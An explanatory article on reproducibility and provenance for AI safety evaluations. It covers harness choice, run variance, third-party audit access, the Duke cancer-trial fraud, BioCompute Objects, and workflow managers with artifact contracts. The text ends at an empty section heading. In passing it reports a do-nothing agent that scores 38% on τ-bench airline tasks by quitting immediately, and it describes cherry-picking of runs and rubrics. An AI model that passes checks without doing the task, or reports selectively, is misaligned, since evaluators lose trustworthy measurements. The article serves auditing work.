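# Provenance and Reproducible Workflows for AI Safety Experiments

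## What it takes to reproduce and audit a machine-learning result

AI companies usually publish a safety report when they release a new model, with claims like "the model completed 12% of the dangerous tasks". The tasks might be break-ins on a practice computer network, or questions about growing a pathogen. The company uses the number to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and governments and customers may rely on it afterwards. Checking the number depends on reproducibility (whether someone else can get the result again) and provenance (the record of which inputs, code, settings and people produced it, and in what order).

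A stranger who wanted to check the 12% would need at least:

- the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or lasting access to the exact version that the company tested
- the prompts, meaning the text of every task and any standing instructions
- the rest of the harness, which is everything placed around the model during a test: besides the prompts, its tools, control logic and retries
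- the seeds, the numbers that start each pseudorandom generator
- the scoring code, which decides what counts as "completed"
- the software versions and the hardware
- the runs that the company made and left out of the report

Any of these can change the result or make it impossible to reproduce. Many models, for example, run only on a provider's servers, and the provider can update or withdraw them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked every model in its own study on 17 August 2026 and found that four of the eight variants in its main table, and ten of the fifteen models it named anywhere, could no longer be queried. Once a provider withdraws a model, other researchers can repeat the test only if the developer has released the weights, which lets them host a copy themselves.

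The choice of harness can affect a benchmark result. τ-bench, a test in which a model handles customer-service requests, comes with four interchangeable harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one of them ends the whole attempt if the model formats a tool call wrongly, while another lets the attempt continue after the same error. A report that names only the model and the benchmark omits which rule applied. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) sets out a fuller description: the harness's name and version, the system prompt or a fingerprint of it, the list of tools, the stopping rule and the environment.

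Hardware and software also affect results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asks for the version of the program that runs the model, the graphics processor and its driver, because identical settings can run different low-level code on different machines. Time and resource limits matter too, since an agent that runs out of memory gets the same score as one that cannot do the task. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, recalibrated the time, processor and memory allowed for each task in version 4.0, timeouts and errors fell.

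The omitted runs are the easiest item to forget. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks from three models in two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If scores varied by 6 points, a company that ran its dangerous-capability tasks several times might get 9%, 12% and 15%, and readers would need the full list of runs to see how it chose which score to report.

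### Evaluations and interpretability studies

The 12% figure comes from an evaluation, an experiment that tests what a model does. Safety claims also rely on interpretability studies, which examine how a model works internally. A researcher might find internal signals that strengthen when the model writes something false, then suppress them and see whether the model's answers change.

Researchers can often run an evaluation through the same interface that customers use, but an interpretability study that looks inside the model requires its weights and its activations, the numbers that flow through the network as it processes text. Many such studies also train a second, smaller network to make sense of the activations, and that network has its own training data and seeds. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that source code is only part of what a rerun needs,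 and this applies to both kinds of experiment. The result may also depend on the weights, the tokeniser (which cuts text into the pieces a model reads), the version of the training data, the seeds and the way particular hardware rounds numbers.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting a consistent result from the same data, code and settings. Exact reproduction requires the two results to match to the last bit. Replication means getting the same finding after changing something, such as the seed, data or model, or after someone else rewrites the code from scratch. If the original result on a set of dangerous tasks was 12%, a colleague who reruns those tasks from the original files and gets 11.8% has probably reproduced it, but not exactly. A second team that writes new tasks of the same kind and also gets about 12% has replicated it.

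These definitions are close to those in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), though the committee behind that report reserved "replicability" for studies that each obtain their own data. It is fair to expect a bit-for-bit match in most computations, but parallel processors can produce slightly different totals from the same inputs. The committee therefore asked for consistent results, not always identical ones, and advised treating each of these totals as an equally credible approximation.

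Some people have swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication", so older papers can mislead. From about 1990, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout required his Stanford students to prepare each thesis so that a colleague could rebuild its figures with a single command, which he called reproducible research. Epidemiologists later kept "replication" for an independent study with fresh data. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the swap to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper, whose author gave little justification beyond finding it reasonable, and which others then copied.

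The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, puts badges on papers whose results another team has checked. In 2016 it adopted definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" for these badges that were the reverse of those used in the rest of science. It swapped them in 2020 to match, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result using the original authors' files, and "Results Replicated" means that a different team got it using files it developed independently. These meanings are reversed on badges issued under the 2016 definitions, such as those from 2019.

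Even plain reproduction often fails. The National Academies heard from a political science journal that has the analysis in every article rerun before publication. The rerun worked on the first attempt for 8 of the first 116 articles and took about eight hours per article.

### What goes into a provenance record

Reruns often fail because nobody recorded what happened the first time. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV, in 2013. Its three basic parts are entities, which are things such as datasets or charts; activities, which use or make entities; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs with some responsibility for an activity.

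*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's crime chart. Using the chart's provenance record, she traces it back to the step that drew it, then to an earlier step that grouped the figures by region, using a government dataset and a list of regions. She also learns that Derek carried out both steps for a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty now knows where the error could have been introduced and whom to ask about it.

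For the 12% figure, the table of scores is an entity, the grading run that generated it is an activity, and the engineer who started the run is an agent. PROV defines these terms for recording what happened, but it doesn't verify the record, so an author can omit a step or describe it wrongly.

Three simpler tools make a record harder to get wrong by accident.

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the hash. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses a hash for each set of test questions, answer key, prompt and grading program, and stores the prompt's hash with every call to a model. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for tests in which one model judges others, hashes the list of sampled test items so that two teams can confirm they used the same ones. Matching hashes show that two people have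 the same file, but not that the file was used in the run.

A container is a packaged software environment. A colleague who runs one built with Python 3.12.13 gets that version, whatever is installed on their own machine. The container doesn't include the graphics processor or its driver, so the record has to list them separately.

A seed lets a program repeat its "random" choices. If a script with seed 7 draws 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000, it will draw the same 100 next time. Seeds are less effective for language models, whose results can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next word. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points at that setting.

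Researchers can record all this by hand or automate much of it with workflow managers, which run an analysis as declared steps, and artifact contracts, which state what each step must produce.

### Who checks, and with what access

The developer's own staff have full access, including to weights, logs, failed runs and internal versions of the model, but they also have the most reason to want a good result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

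Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its claims, have less of that conflict but far less access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, through an interface that takes in text and returns text. With that access they can run a new evaluation, but they can't learn how many runs the company discarded or do most interpretability work. A few government institutes had also seen models' written reasoning or internal documents. Regulators rarely saw even the terms on which evaluators worked, which were set by confidential contracts. Academic researchers also mostly have public access, but with open-weight models they can examine everything the developer released.

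*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposed common format for evaluation results, includes a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the evaluation, because how to interpret a score depends on who ran the test.

Audits with more access give more certainty but cost more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months, mostly accept the company's statements, and cost perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they work for months, rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations, and can catch the company selecting favourable results. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this costs $1 million or more, with wide uncertainty. In January 2026 they judged that the two highest levels, which involve full access to the models' internals, were not yet feasible.

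Companies have a fair reason to withhold some material, since a complete set of prompts and methods for testing a model on biological weapons could help someone build one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, accept this but argue that secrecy should then weaken the claim. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to release their test materials by default, or show them to a confidential panel where release is risky. If even a panel cannot see the materials, the claim could stay in the paper as background but could not support a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold". Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, since a copy with its refusals relaxed differs from the system that customers use.

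The panel is the weak point. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to sit on it and that some of those people have ties to the companies under review. But the alternative is the current system. According to their paper, when companies claim that outside testers found no added risk of biological or similar weapons, they almost never publish the protocol behind the claim.

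### Three questions about a result

"Is this result reproducible?" runs together several questions that can have different answers. For the 12%, and for every case in the sections that follow, it helps to ask them separately:

1. Can someone run the same computation again? With the same weights, prompts, harness, seeds and scoring code, the test should give 12%, or close to it.
2. Does the finding survive a change? A new seed, reworded tasks, a related model or independently written scoring code should leave the conclusion standing.
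3. Can an outsider confirm what the company ran? The company may say that it tested the model it released, on all the tasks, and reported every run. Someone outside needs grounds for believing this beyond the company's word, such as access to the logs or a test inside a secure enclave, hardware that shields a computation even from the machine's operator.

A reproducible result isn't always auditable, or the reverse. A company might rerun its own test every night and get 12% each time, while nobody outside the company can confirm any of it. An auditor might also watch every step of a test whose result disappears when the random seed changes.

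The first question is the easiest to satisfy, and even a wrong result can satisfy it perfectly. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. The scoring code checks the final database and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain words. An agent that quits immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks. The score is the same whether one counts tasks passed at least once in several attempts or only those passed every time, because the agent behaves identically on each attempt.

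Rerunning the test would not reveal the fault, and neither would a perfect record of the run, because the record would accurately describe a bad test. Someone has to read the scoring code or run the test with an agent that should fail. The National Academies make a related point that rerunning shared code repeats its mistakes, but publishing it gives other people a chance to find them. Other people did find this fault, but more than a year later, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench still counted an empty run as a pass.

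## The Duke cancer trials and the standards that followed

From 2007 to 2010, doctors at Duke University in North Carolina used computer models to choose chemotherapy for some cancer patients. The models did not work. Two statisticians in Texas had started asking questions before the first of these patients enrolled, but the Duke team had documented its analysis so poorly that it took years to show what was wrong.

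Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke described the method in the journal *Nature Medicine* in 2006. It relied on cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) had a standard set of 60 such lines and had published how each responded to many drugs. For each drug, the Duke team:

1. picked the cell lines that the drug harmed most ("sensitive") and least ("resistant")
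2. found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, using microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once
3. fitted a model to those genes, which could then predict from a patient's tumour sample whether the drug would work

A follow-up paper in 2007 suggested that choosing between two breast cancer treatments in this way might raise the response rate from 44% to 70%. Duke meanwhile opened three trials in which the predictions decided which drugs patients received. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report that NCI requested from a US advisory body on health, gives the enrolment figures and dates:

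| Trial | Drugs with a model | Patients enrolled (planned) | Suspended | Resumed | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | cisplatin | 47 (80) | 6 October 2009 | 12 February 2010 | 4 November 2010 |
| Early lung cancer | pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 24 (117) | 6 October 2009 | 11 February 2010 | 3 February 2011 |
| Early breast cancer | doxorubicin, docetaxel | 56 (270) | 19 October 2009 | 12 February 2010 | 4 November 2010 |

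Duke suspended all three for a second time on 23 July 2010, and they never restarted.

### How Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the analysis

Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how they had to work backwards from the published files and figures. For doxorubicin, the Duke team had posted a table of gene activity without the names of the genes, cell lines or patients. Baggerly and Coombes worked out by experiment how the team had rescaled the numbers, rescaled NCI's public data in the same way, and compared rows until all 8,958 matched. That told them which cell lines the team had used. Most of the errors they then found were simple.

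In several gene lists, every name was off by one row. Suppose a table lists genes A, B and C, and the software reports that the second and third genes matter. Someone who looks up rows 2 and 3 in a spreadsheet with a header row will write down A and B instead of B and C. In the cisplatin study, the published genes did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines, but the genes one row further down did. With that correction, Baggerly and Coombes reproduced the published figure exactly and matched 41 of the 45 listed genes. The other four were DNA-repair genes, which the Duke paper had singled out as biological support for the result. The software had not selected them, and two of them came from a chip that the experiment hadn't used.

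The labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were sometimes reversed. If one file uses 1 for sensitive and the next step reads 1 as resistant, the model learns the pattern backwards and recommends the drug to the patients it will not help. To test the doxorubicin model, the Duke team used samples from 122 leukaemia patients and counted 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. According to the data source the team cited, 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one place. They also found the labels reversed for pemetrexed, which one of the trials was using.

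Some samples appeared more than once, which can distort a model's measured accuracy. If four of the ten samples in a test set are copies from one patient, a model that is right about that patient and three of the other six scores 70%. Counting each patient once, it is right about four of seven, or 57%. Only 84 of the 122 leukaemia samples were distinct, and one sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

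In another mix-up, a figure in a paper on the drug temozolomide actually showed the cisplatin results. The breast cancer study reported an accuracy of 0.943 for its best-performing prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348. When they tried the general method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Four years of warnings

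Baggerly and his colleagues wrote to the Duke team from November 2006 to June 2007 without resolving the problems. *Nature Medicine* published their criticisms in November 2007, alongside a reply in which Potti and Nevins called the approach "reproducible and robust". Three journals, including *Nature Medicine*, then rejected further letters. The breast cancer trial opened in April 2008.

After the full reconstruction came out in September 2009, NCI, which had concerns of its own, contacted Duke. Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the method. On 9 November, during the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report on newly posted data in which all the validation samples were mislabeled. The Institute of Medicine found that Nevins asked the university to withhold this report from the reviewers, and that the university agreed because it feared biasing them. The reviewers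 could not find a description of the approach detailed enough to replicate it, but they called it "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed.

NCI staff then asked for the data and code behind the cisplatin test and couldn't reproduce the published results. In June 2010 they told Duke to find the original data. The second suspension came a month later, after a separate scandal. In the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter, *Prominent Duke Scientist Claimed Prizes He Didn’t Win, Including Rhodes Scholarship* reported that Potti had invented some of his honours, and more than 30 statisticians wrote to NCI's director about the trials.

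William Barry, a Duke statistician, eventually found the source data for one of the experiments said to validate the cisplatin test. The drug-sensitivity values differed from those the team had given NCI. The test's predictions matched the incorrect values given to NCI but had no relation to the values in the source data. In an email The Cancer Letter obtained, Nevins, who had defended the work for four years, told his co-authors that the cisplatin model could not distinguish responders from non-responders once the clinical labels were correct.

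### Locking the procedure before using it on patients

The Institute of Medicine could not impose rules, but its report recommended a fixed order of work for tests based on thousands of molecular measurements. The central step is "lock-down", in which researchers record the complete computational procedure and then stop changing it. Besides the list of genes, the record has to cover every step applied to the raw data and the formulas that turn the data into a prediction, including any cut-off. The Duke team had published gene lists without the full procedure. It had also used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, which a locked model would not allow.

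The recommended order is:

1. Build the model on one set of samples, then lock the computation.
2. Confirm it on samples that played no part in building it, ideally from other hospitals, without knowing how those patients fared.
3. Release the data, code and full procedure.
4. Validate the test in a certified clinical laboratory, and lock the laboratory method too.
5. Only then use it in a trial. Any later change sends the test back to step 4 and needs approval from an ethics board.

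Some models involve random steps, so the same tumour could be classified as sensitive in one run and resistant in the next. In its report, the Institute of Medicine also asked researchers to store their random seeds, report how much the results vary over several runs, and choose a single seed before the confirmation step. It called Duke's failure to do this a significant error. Fixing the seed makes the computation repeatable, but it takes several runs to show whether a patient's result depended on chance.

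A developer testing an AI model could follow the same order by fixing its prompts, scoring code and danger threshold before the run it will use to decide whether to release the model. The developer then could not move the threshold after seeing the score.

### BioCompute Objects

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) face a related problem when a company supports a drug application with DNA sequencing data that has passed through a long chain of programs. They need to know what each program did. BioCompute, a project conceived in 2012, developed a standard format for describing such an analysis. The engineering association IEEE published the format in 2020 as IEEE 2791-2020.

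A BioCompute Object is a structured text file that both people and software can read. Its contents fall into eight "domains", of which BioCompute requires five:

| Domain | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | name, version, review history and contributors | yes |
| Usability | the purpose of the analysis in plain language | yes |
| Description | the steps, in order, and the tools used | yes |
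| Execution | the scripts and software environment needed to run it | yes |
| Input and output | the files that go in and come out | yes |
| Parametric | settings that affect the result | no |
| Error | known limits and expected errors | no |
| Extension | anything else, in a format that the author defines | no |

BioCompute's *BCO Cheat Sheet*, written for FDA reviewers, starts with quick checks of whether the file has a unique identifier and whether anyone has modified it. The reviewer can then follow the analysis from raw data to result. *Enabling precision medicine via standard communication of HTS provenance, analysis, and results*, a paper proposing the format, lists what reviewers have to establish, including whether the sequencing was sound and whether the company used the right programs and settings. For example, if a company reports that a virus has a drug-resistance mutation, the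 reviewer could look up the cut-off for counting a mutation as present and ask what happens with a stricter one.

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2024) explains that a BioCompute Object mainly describes a method, with values from an example run, whereas the paper's own format documents one specific run. A company could therefore submit a valid BioCompute Object that doesn't show an auditor whether the company followed that method on the data in its application. Software can check that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, but not that their contents are true.

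In July 2020 the FDA's *Electronic Submissions; Data Standards* announced support for the format in applications for new drugs, generic drugs and biological products, and for permission to test drugs in people. Companies may use the format but don't have to. According to FDA material, three of the agency's centres adopted it to reduce delays in handling submissions. Several commercial platforms for analysing genomes work with the format, as *Playbook workflow builder* notes, and authors can combine it with workflow languages such as Nextflow. IEEE lists the standard as active. As of 2026, this is much better evidence that companies can use the format than that most of them do.

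### What a provenance record would have caught

Duke's trials used microarrays rather than sequencing, but a similar record could have described them. If it had linked every published figure to the files and code behind it, readers could have traced the temozolomide figure to the cisplatin analysis. They could also have seen that the extra DNA-repair genes were not in the software's output. The shift in the gene lists would have been just as visible if someone had introduced it while copying the lists by hand. But if a script had caused the shift, the record would have included that script, and every rerun would have repeated the error.

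Identifiers make duplicated samples easy to spot, but only if someone checks for them. In 2008 the Duke team replaced its unlabelled doxorubicin table with a list of 95 samples and their identifiers. Baggerly and Coombes found that 15 were repeats and that six samples were listed as both sensitive and resistant, in one case on neighbouring lines. A program that rejected repeated identifiers would have prevented these errors, and artifact contracts can include such checks.

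A record would have preserved some of the other errors without drawing attention to them. A column of zeros and ones looks valid even when the labels are reversed, so a rerun gives the same wrong answer. A careful reader could have traced the labels back to the original leukaemia study and seen that the proportions had flipped. The breast cancer study had a design flaw. Its data files included dates showing that the laboratory had processed all the samples from one treatment group at a different time from the rest. The laboratory had also used a different scanner for that group, so differences between the groups could have come from the equipment.

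A documented formula can also be wrong. To predict the response to four drugs given together, the Duke team combined the probabilities of response to each one, here called T, F, A and C, as follows:

P = T + F + A + C − (T × F × A × C)

If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives a "probability" of 1.94. If the drugs act independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.94. The results were all above 1, so the team rescaled them to fit between 0 and 1. A provenance record would have included both the calculation and the rescaling, and a rerun would have repeated them.

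Falsified data is harder to detect than honest mistakes. Baggerly and Coombes wrote in 2009 as though they were dealing with honest mistakes. The Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered data to make the models look more accurate. Among other changes, it found that he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients and given NCI altered cisplatin data. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings. By then journals had retracted more than ten papers, according to Retraction Watch's *It’s official* (2015).

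Twelve of the 24 reversals went in each direction, so the totals stayed at 34 responders and 99 non-responders and a simple count would have missed them. A provenance record that began with the altered file could have been complete, with matching hashes and an exact rerun, without revealing the change. Finding it required comparing the file with a copy outside Potti's control, such as the one at MD Anderson, which had treated the patients. A record protects against this kind of fraud only if it goes back to the source and someone independent holds the original data or its hash.

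A provenance record also has to include what the researchers left out. Error Statistics' *Findings of the Office of Research Misconduct* (2015), a blog post, quotes a whistleblower's allegation that the Duke team kept only the samples that best fitted the model. A list of the samples in the final analysis would not reveal those exclusions.

Better records would probably have shortened the dispute. Potti and Nevins could reply in 2007 that their critics had used different methods, and nobody outside Duke had the complete code and data to test that. By November 2009, though, Duke had a specific report of mislabelled data and kept it from its own reviewers. The Institute of Medicine also found that a genomics institute had run the trials outside the cancer centre's usual oversight, and that some investigators held patents on the tests or had financial ties to companies set up to sell them. Duke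 later contacted 162 of Potti's co-authors about their 40 papers. About two-thirds of the papers needed full or partial retraction, but none of the co-authors had asked for one before Duke contacted them. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) pointed out that the federal misconduct finding concerned only Potti and did not address the university's responsibility.

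## Workflow managers and artifact contracts, with a safety evaluation as the example

Baggerly and Coombes had to work out from published files which steps the Duke team had run and in what order. With a workflow manager, researchers write down the steps before running them, because the software runs only the steps they have declared. Snakemake and Nextflow, two workflow managers that originated in genomics, can also run tests of AI models.

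Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know how often a company's model refuses dangerous requests. The test has 200 prompts and five steps:

1. fetch: download version 2.1 of a public list of 200 dangerous requests
2. build: put each request into a template that adds the standing instructions
3. query: send the 200 prompts to the model and save its replies
4. score: apply a rubric, a written set of rules for what counts as a refusal
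5. aggregate: calculate the refusal rate

In this invented example the model refuses 164 of the 200 requests, or 82%.

Workflow managers prevent a mistake that an engineer can make when running five scripts by hand, which is forgetting to rerun a step after its inputs change. If she edits the template on Tuesday and queries the model again but forgets to rescore, her report will combine Tuesday's prompts with Monday's refusal rate.

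### From rules to a graph

In Snakemake, the engineer writes a rule for each step. The one for scoring might look like this:

```
rule score:
    input:
        script="score.py",
        responses="responses.jsonl",
        rubric="rubric.md"
    output:
        "scores.jsonl"
    container:
        "docker://example/scorer:1.4"
    shell:
        "python {input.script} {input.responses} {input.rubric} > {output}"
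```

The rule lists the files that the step needs, the file it makes, the container it runs in and the command.

Snakemake works backwards from the file the engineer requests. If she requests `summary.json`, which holds the refusal rate, Snakemake finds the rule that makes it (aggregate), then the rule that makes that rule's input, `scores.jsonl`, and so on back to the start. The result is a dependency graph, which shows which steps need the output of which others. The graph here is a straight line. If she tested three models on the same prompts, the graph would split into three branches at the query step, and Snakemake could run them at the same time. She wouldn't need to write three sets of rules, because Snakemake supports wildcards, placeholders in file names that let one rule cover many files, as its *Snakefiles and Rules* describes.

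Nextflow works forwards, starting each step when data arrives, so scoring could begin on the first reply while the model was still answering the other 199 prompts. Nextflow's developers argue that this suits very large analyses better because Snakemake has to work out the whole graph in advance, but it makes little difference for a workflow with five steps.

### The same analysis on two computers

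Both programs can run each step in its own container, so that scoring and aggregation can use different versions of the same software. Di Tommaso, Chatzou and colleagues (2017), in *Nextflow enables reproducible computational workflows*, showed why this matters by running the same analyses on different operating systems. One of the analyses used Companion, which combines 39 programs to find the genes in a genome. Given the DNA of the parasite *Leishmania infantum*, Companion found 7,771 genes on a Mac and 7,781 on Amazon's version of Linux. The two runs also placed some genes at different positions.

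Every rerun on the same system gave the same answer, so a researcher with one computer would have seen no sign of a problem. When the team ran Companion in a container, the two systems gave identical results. The improvement probably came from the container more than from Nextflow, since Companion was already a Nextflow pipeline.

In *Using the Nextflow framework for reproducible in-silico omics analyses*, Di Tommaso, Floden and colleagues describe a second comparison, in which they looked for genes that were more active in some samples than in others. Of 6,138 such genes, 67 were significant only on the Mac and 72 only on Linux. Containers removed this difference too.

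In the refusal test, containers would keep the software for scoring and aggregation the same across runs. They would do less for the query step if the model runs on the company's servers, because the container would hold only the program that sends the prompts.

### Rerunning 27,000 notebooks

Many researchers use Jupyter notebooks instead of workflow managers. A notebook combines code, comments and results in one document, and its author can run the pieces of code in any order. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected the notebooks that accompany biomedical papers and tried to rerun those written in Python, without human help:

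| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Found in code repositories linked from papers | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the software packages they needed | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 6% of the notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun gave the original results. Among those that ran to the end, 73% did, so the main difficulty was getting them to finish. In 6,588 cases, the notebook stopped because a package was missing or would not load, even though all its listed dependencies had installed. A container would probably have prevented most of these failures. Another 1,249 notebooks stopped because they couldn't find or open a file, often because the author had left out the data or used a file path from their own computer.

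Nobody tried to repair the notebooks by hand, and a patient colleague could have fixed some of them. The study also had no comparison group of papers that used workflow managers, so it can't show how much those would have helped. Samuel and Mietchen also had to patch their own code when they repeated their 2021 study in 2023, partly because packages it relied on had changed.

### A contract for the scoring step

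A Snakemake rule requires the scoring step to produce a file called `scores.jsonl`, but it doesn't require the file to contain 200 scores. An artifact contract adds requirements for the file's contents.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Artifact-based Agent Framework for Adaptive and Reproducible Medical Image Processing*, use such contracts in a system for hospital scans, where an AI agent chooses the processing steps and Snakemake runs them. They define each artifact *a* as a triple:

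a = (t, φ, ψ)

Here t is the artifact's type, φ its attributes (such as a scan's resolution) and ψ its provenance, meaning the rule that made it and what that rule depended on. For the scores in the refusal test, the contract could be:

| Part | Requirement for `scores.jsonl` |
|---|---|
| Type (t) | a list of scores, with one record per line |
| Attributes (φ) | exactly 200 records, each with a prompt ID, a verdict and a reason; every ID appears in `prompts.jsonl` and none appears twice; the verdict is "refused", "complied" or "unclear" |
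| Provenance (ψ) | made by the rule "score"; lists the hashes of `responses.jsonl`, `rubric.md` and `score.py`, and the container's identifier |

A short program can check all this as soon as the step finishes. Suppose three requests to the model timed out and the file has only 197 records. The check stops the workflow, and the engineer can resend the three prompts. Without it, the aggregation script might divide 164 by 197 and report 83%. A similar contract for the query step could reject empty replies, which a poorly written rubric might count as refusals.

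Contracts also make it easier to answer questions about a run. Zuo and colleagues asked a language model questions about their files, such as how many images came from a Siemens scanner and had slices thicker than 1 mm. The model got 10% to 20% of these filtering and counting questions right when given only folder and file names, and 90% to 95% when given the contract's records. Most of the remaining errors came from scans whose original labels were incomplete or corrupted.

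Zuo and colleagues also report that their system is reproducible. They ran the agent twice on each of nine tasks and found that the dependency graphs matched every time, but they did not compare the processed images. By this standard, the refusal test would count as reproducible even if someone had swapped the model between runs, because the graph would still have the same five steps.

A file can also meet its contract and still be wrong. Suppose the model replies "I can't help with that, but in general you would start by..." and then gives full instructions. If the scoring script checks only for "I can't help", it will record a refusal, with a valid ID, verdict and reason.

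*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) acknowledges this limit. It describes a system that uses 23 specialised AI agents to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. The system's contract lists the files a run must produce, including a literature review, a research plan and an assessment of the results. In stricter modes, the software also runs checks, such as whether claims can be traced to evidence. But Abdelmoneum and colleagues write that it "cannot certify scientific correctness", and they leave that judgement to people.

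### The chain of hashes

Each step's record includes the hashes of the files it used and the file it made. Because one step's output is the next step's input, the records form a chain. The table shows the chain for the refusal test in three situations. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

| Step | Main inputs | Output | First run | New rubric | Model changed, run from scratch |
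|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | list of requests, version 2.1 | `items.jsonl` | a41c | a41c | a41c |
| Build | items, template | `prompts.jsonl` | 7b52 | 7b52 | 7b52 |
| Query | prompts, model name, settings | `responses.jsonl` | 5d18 | 5d18 | d6e4 |
| Score | responses, rubric | `scores.jsonl` | c960 | f207 | 3b0f |
| Aggregate | scores | `summary.json` | 84bb | 1e9a | 92c8 |

A reader who doubts the 82% can start from `summary.json` (84bb), see that it came from the scores with hash c960, and follow the chain back to the original requests. If someone has since edited a prompt, the hash of the file containing it will no longer be 7b52.

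The chain is weak at the query step. The hash 7b52 identifies the file of prompts, but the program that sends them might add an instruction or cut off a long prompt. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) recommends also hashing each request exactly as it leaves the computer, which ties the prompts described in a paper to the data sent to the model.

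### Changing the rubric

Suppose the evaluator decides that a reply with a warning followed by partial instructions should no longer count as a refusal. The engineer edits `rubric.md` and runs the workflow again. Because `rubric.md` is an input to the scoring step and is now newer than that step's output, Snakemake reruns scoring and then aggregation. It doesn't rerun the first three steps, which saves 200 calls to the model. The refusal rate falls from 82% to, say, 75%. Both figures come from the same replies, so the evaluator knows that the model's behaviour didn't cause the drop.

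This works only if the rule lists the rubric as an input. If `score.py` read the rubric but the rule didn't list it, Snakemake would keep the old scores after the rubric changed.

Workflow managers differ in which changes cause them to rerun a step. According to *Getting started with Snakemake*, a guide from the French research institute I2BC, Snakemake by default reruns a step when its code, set of input files, settings or software environment changes, or when an input file is newer than the output. Before version 7.8.0, it compared only file modification times. In those versions, an engineer who raised the model's temperature from 0 to 1 in the query rule could have kept the replies from temperature 0 without noticing.

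Nextflow gives each task an identifier and, if the engineer uses the "resume" option, reuses the stored result when the identifier hasn't changed. Carpentries Incubator's training course *Workflow caching and checkpointing* explains that the identifier is a 128-bit hash of the task's inputs, command, container, software environment and any supporting scripts it runs. Seqera, the company behind Nextflow, notes in its guide *cache and resume* that even renaming a step makes Nextflow run it again.

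According to Seqera's *cache* page, Nextflow by default uses each input file's name, size and time of last change in this hash, rather than its contents. The "lenient" setting uses only the name and size, and "deep" uses the contents. If someone corrects a label from 0 to 1, the file stays the same size, so Nextflow would reuse the old result under "lenient". Under the default, copying the files to another machine can change their times and make Nextflow query the model again unnecessarily. "Deep" avoids both problems but takes longer on large files.

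The new rubric also creates a record-keeping problem, because Snakemake writes the new `scores.jsonl` over the old one. Unless the engineer keeps both files, an evaluator could try five rubrics, publish the most convenient result and leave a complete record of only that run.

The new number also has to replace the old one everywhere it appears. The radiology audit found that after the researchers had corrected one source file, the public download, tables and figures still had the old version, because someone had to update each of them by hand. If the report's tables and charts are also steps in the workflow, running it with a new rubric will update them automatically.

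### When the provider changes the model

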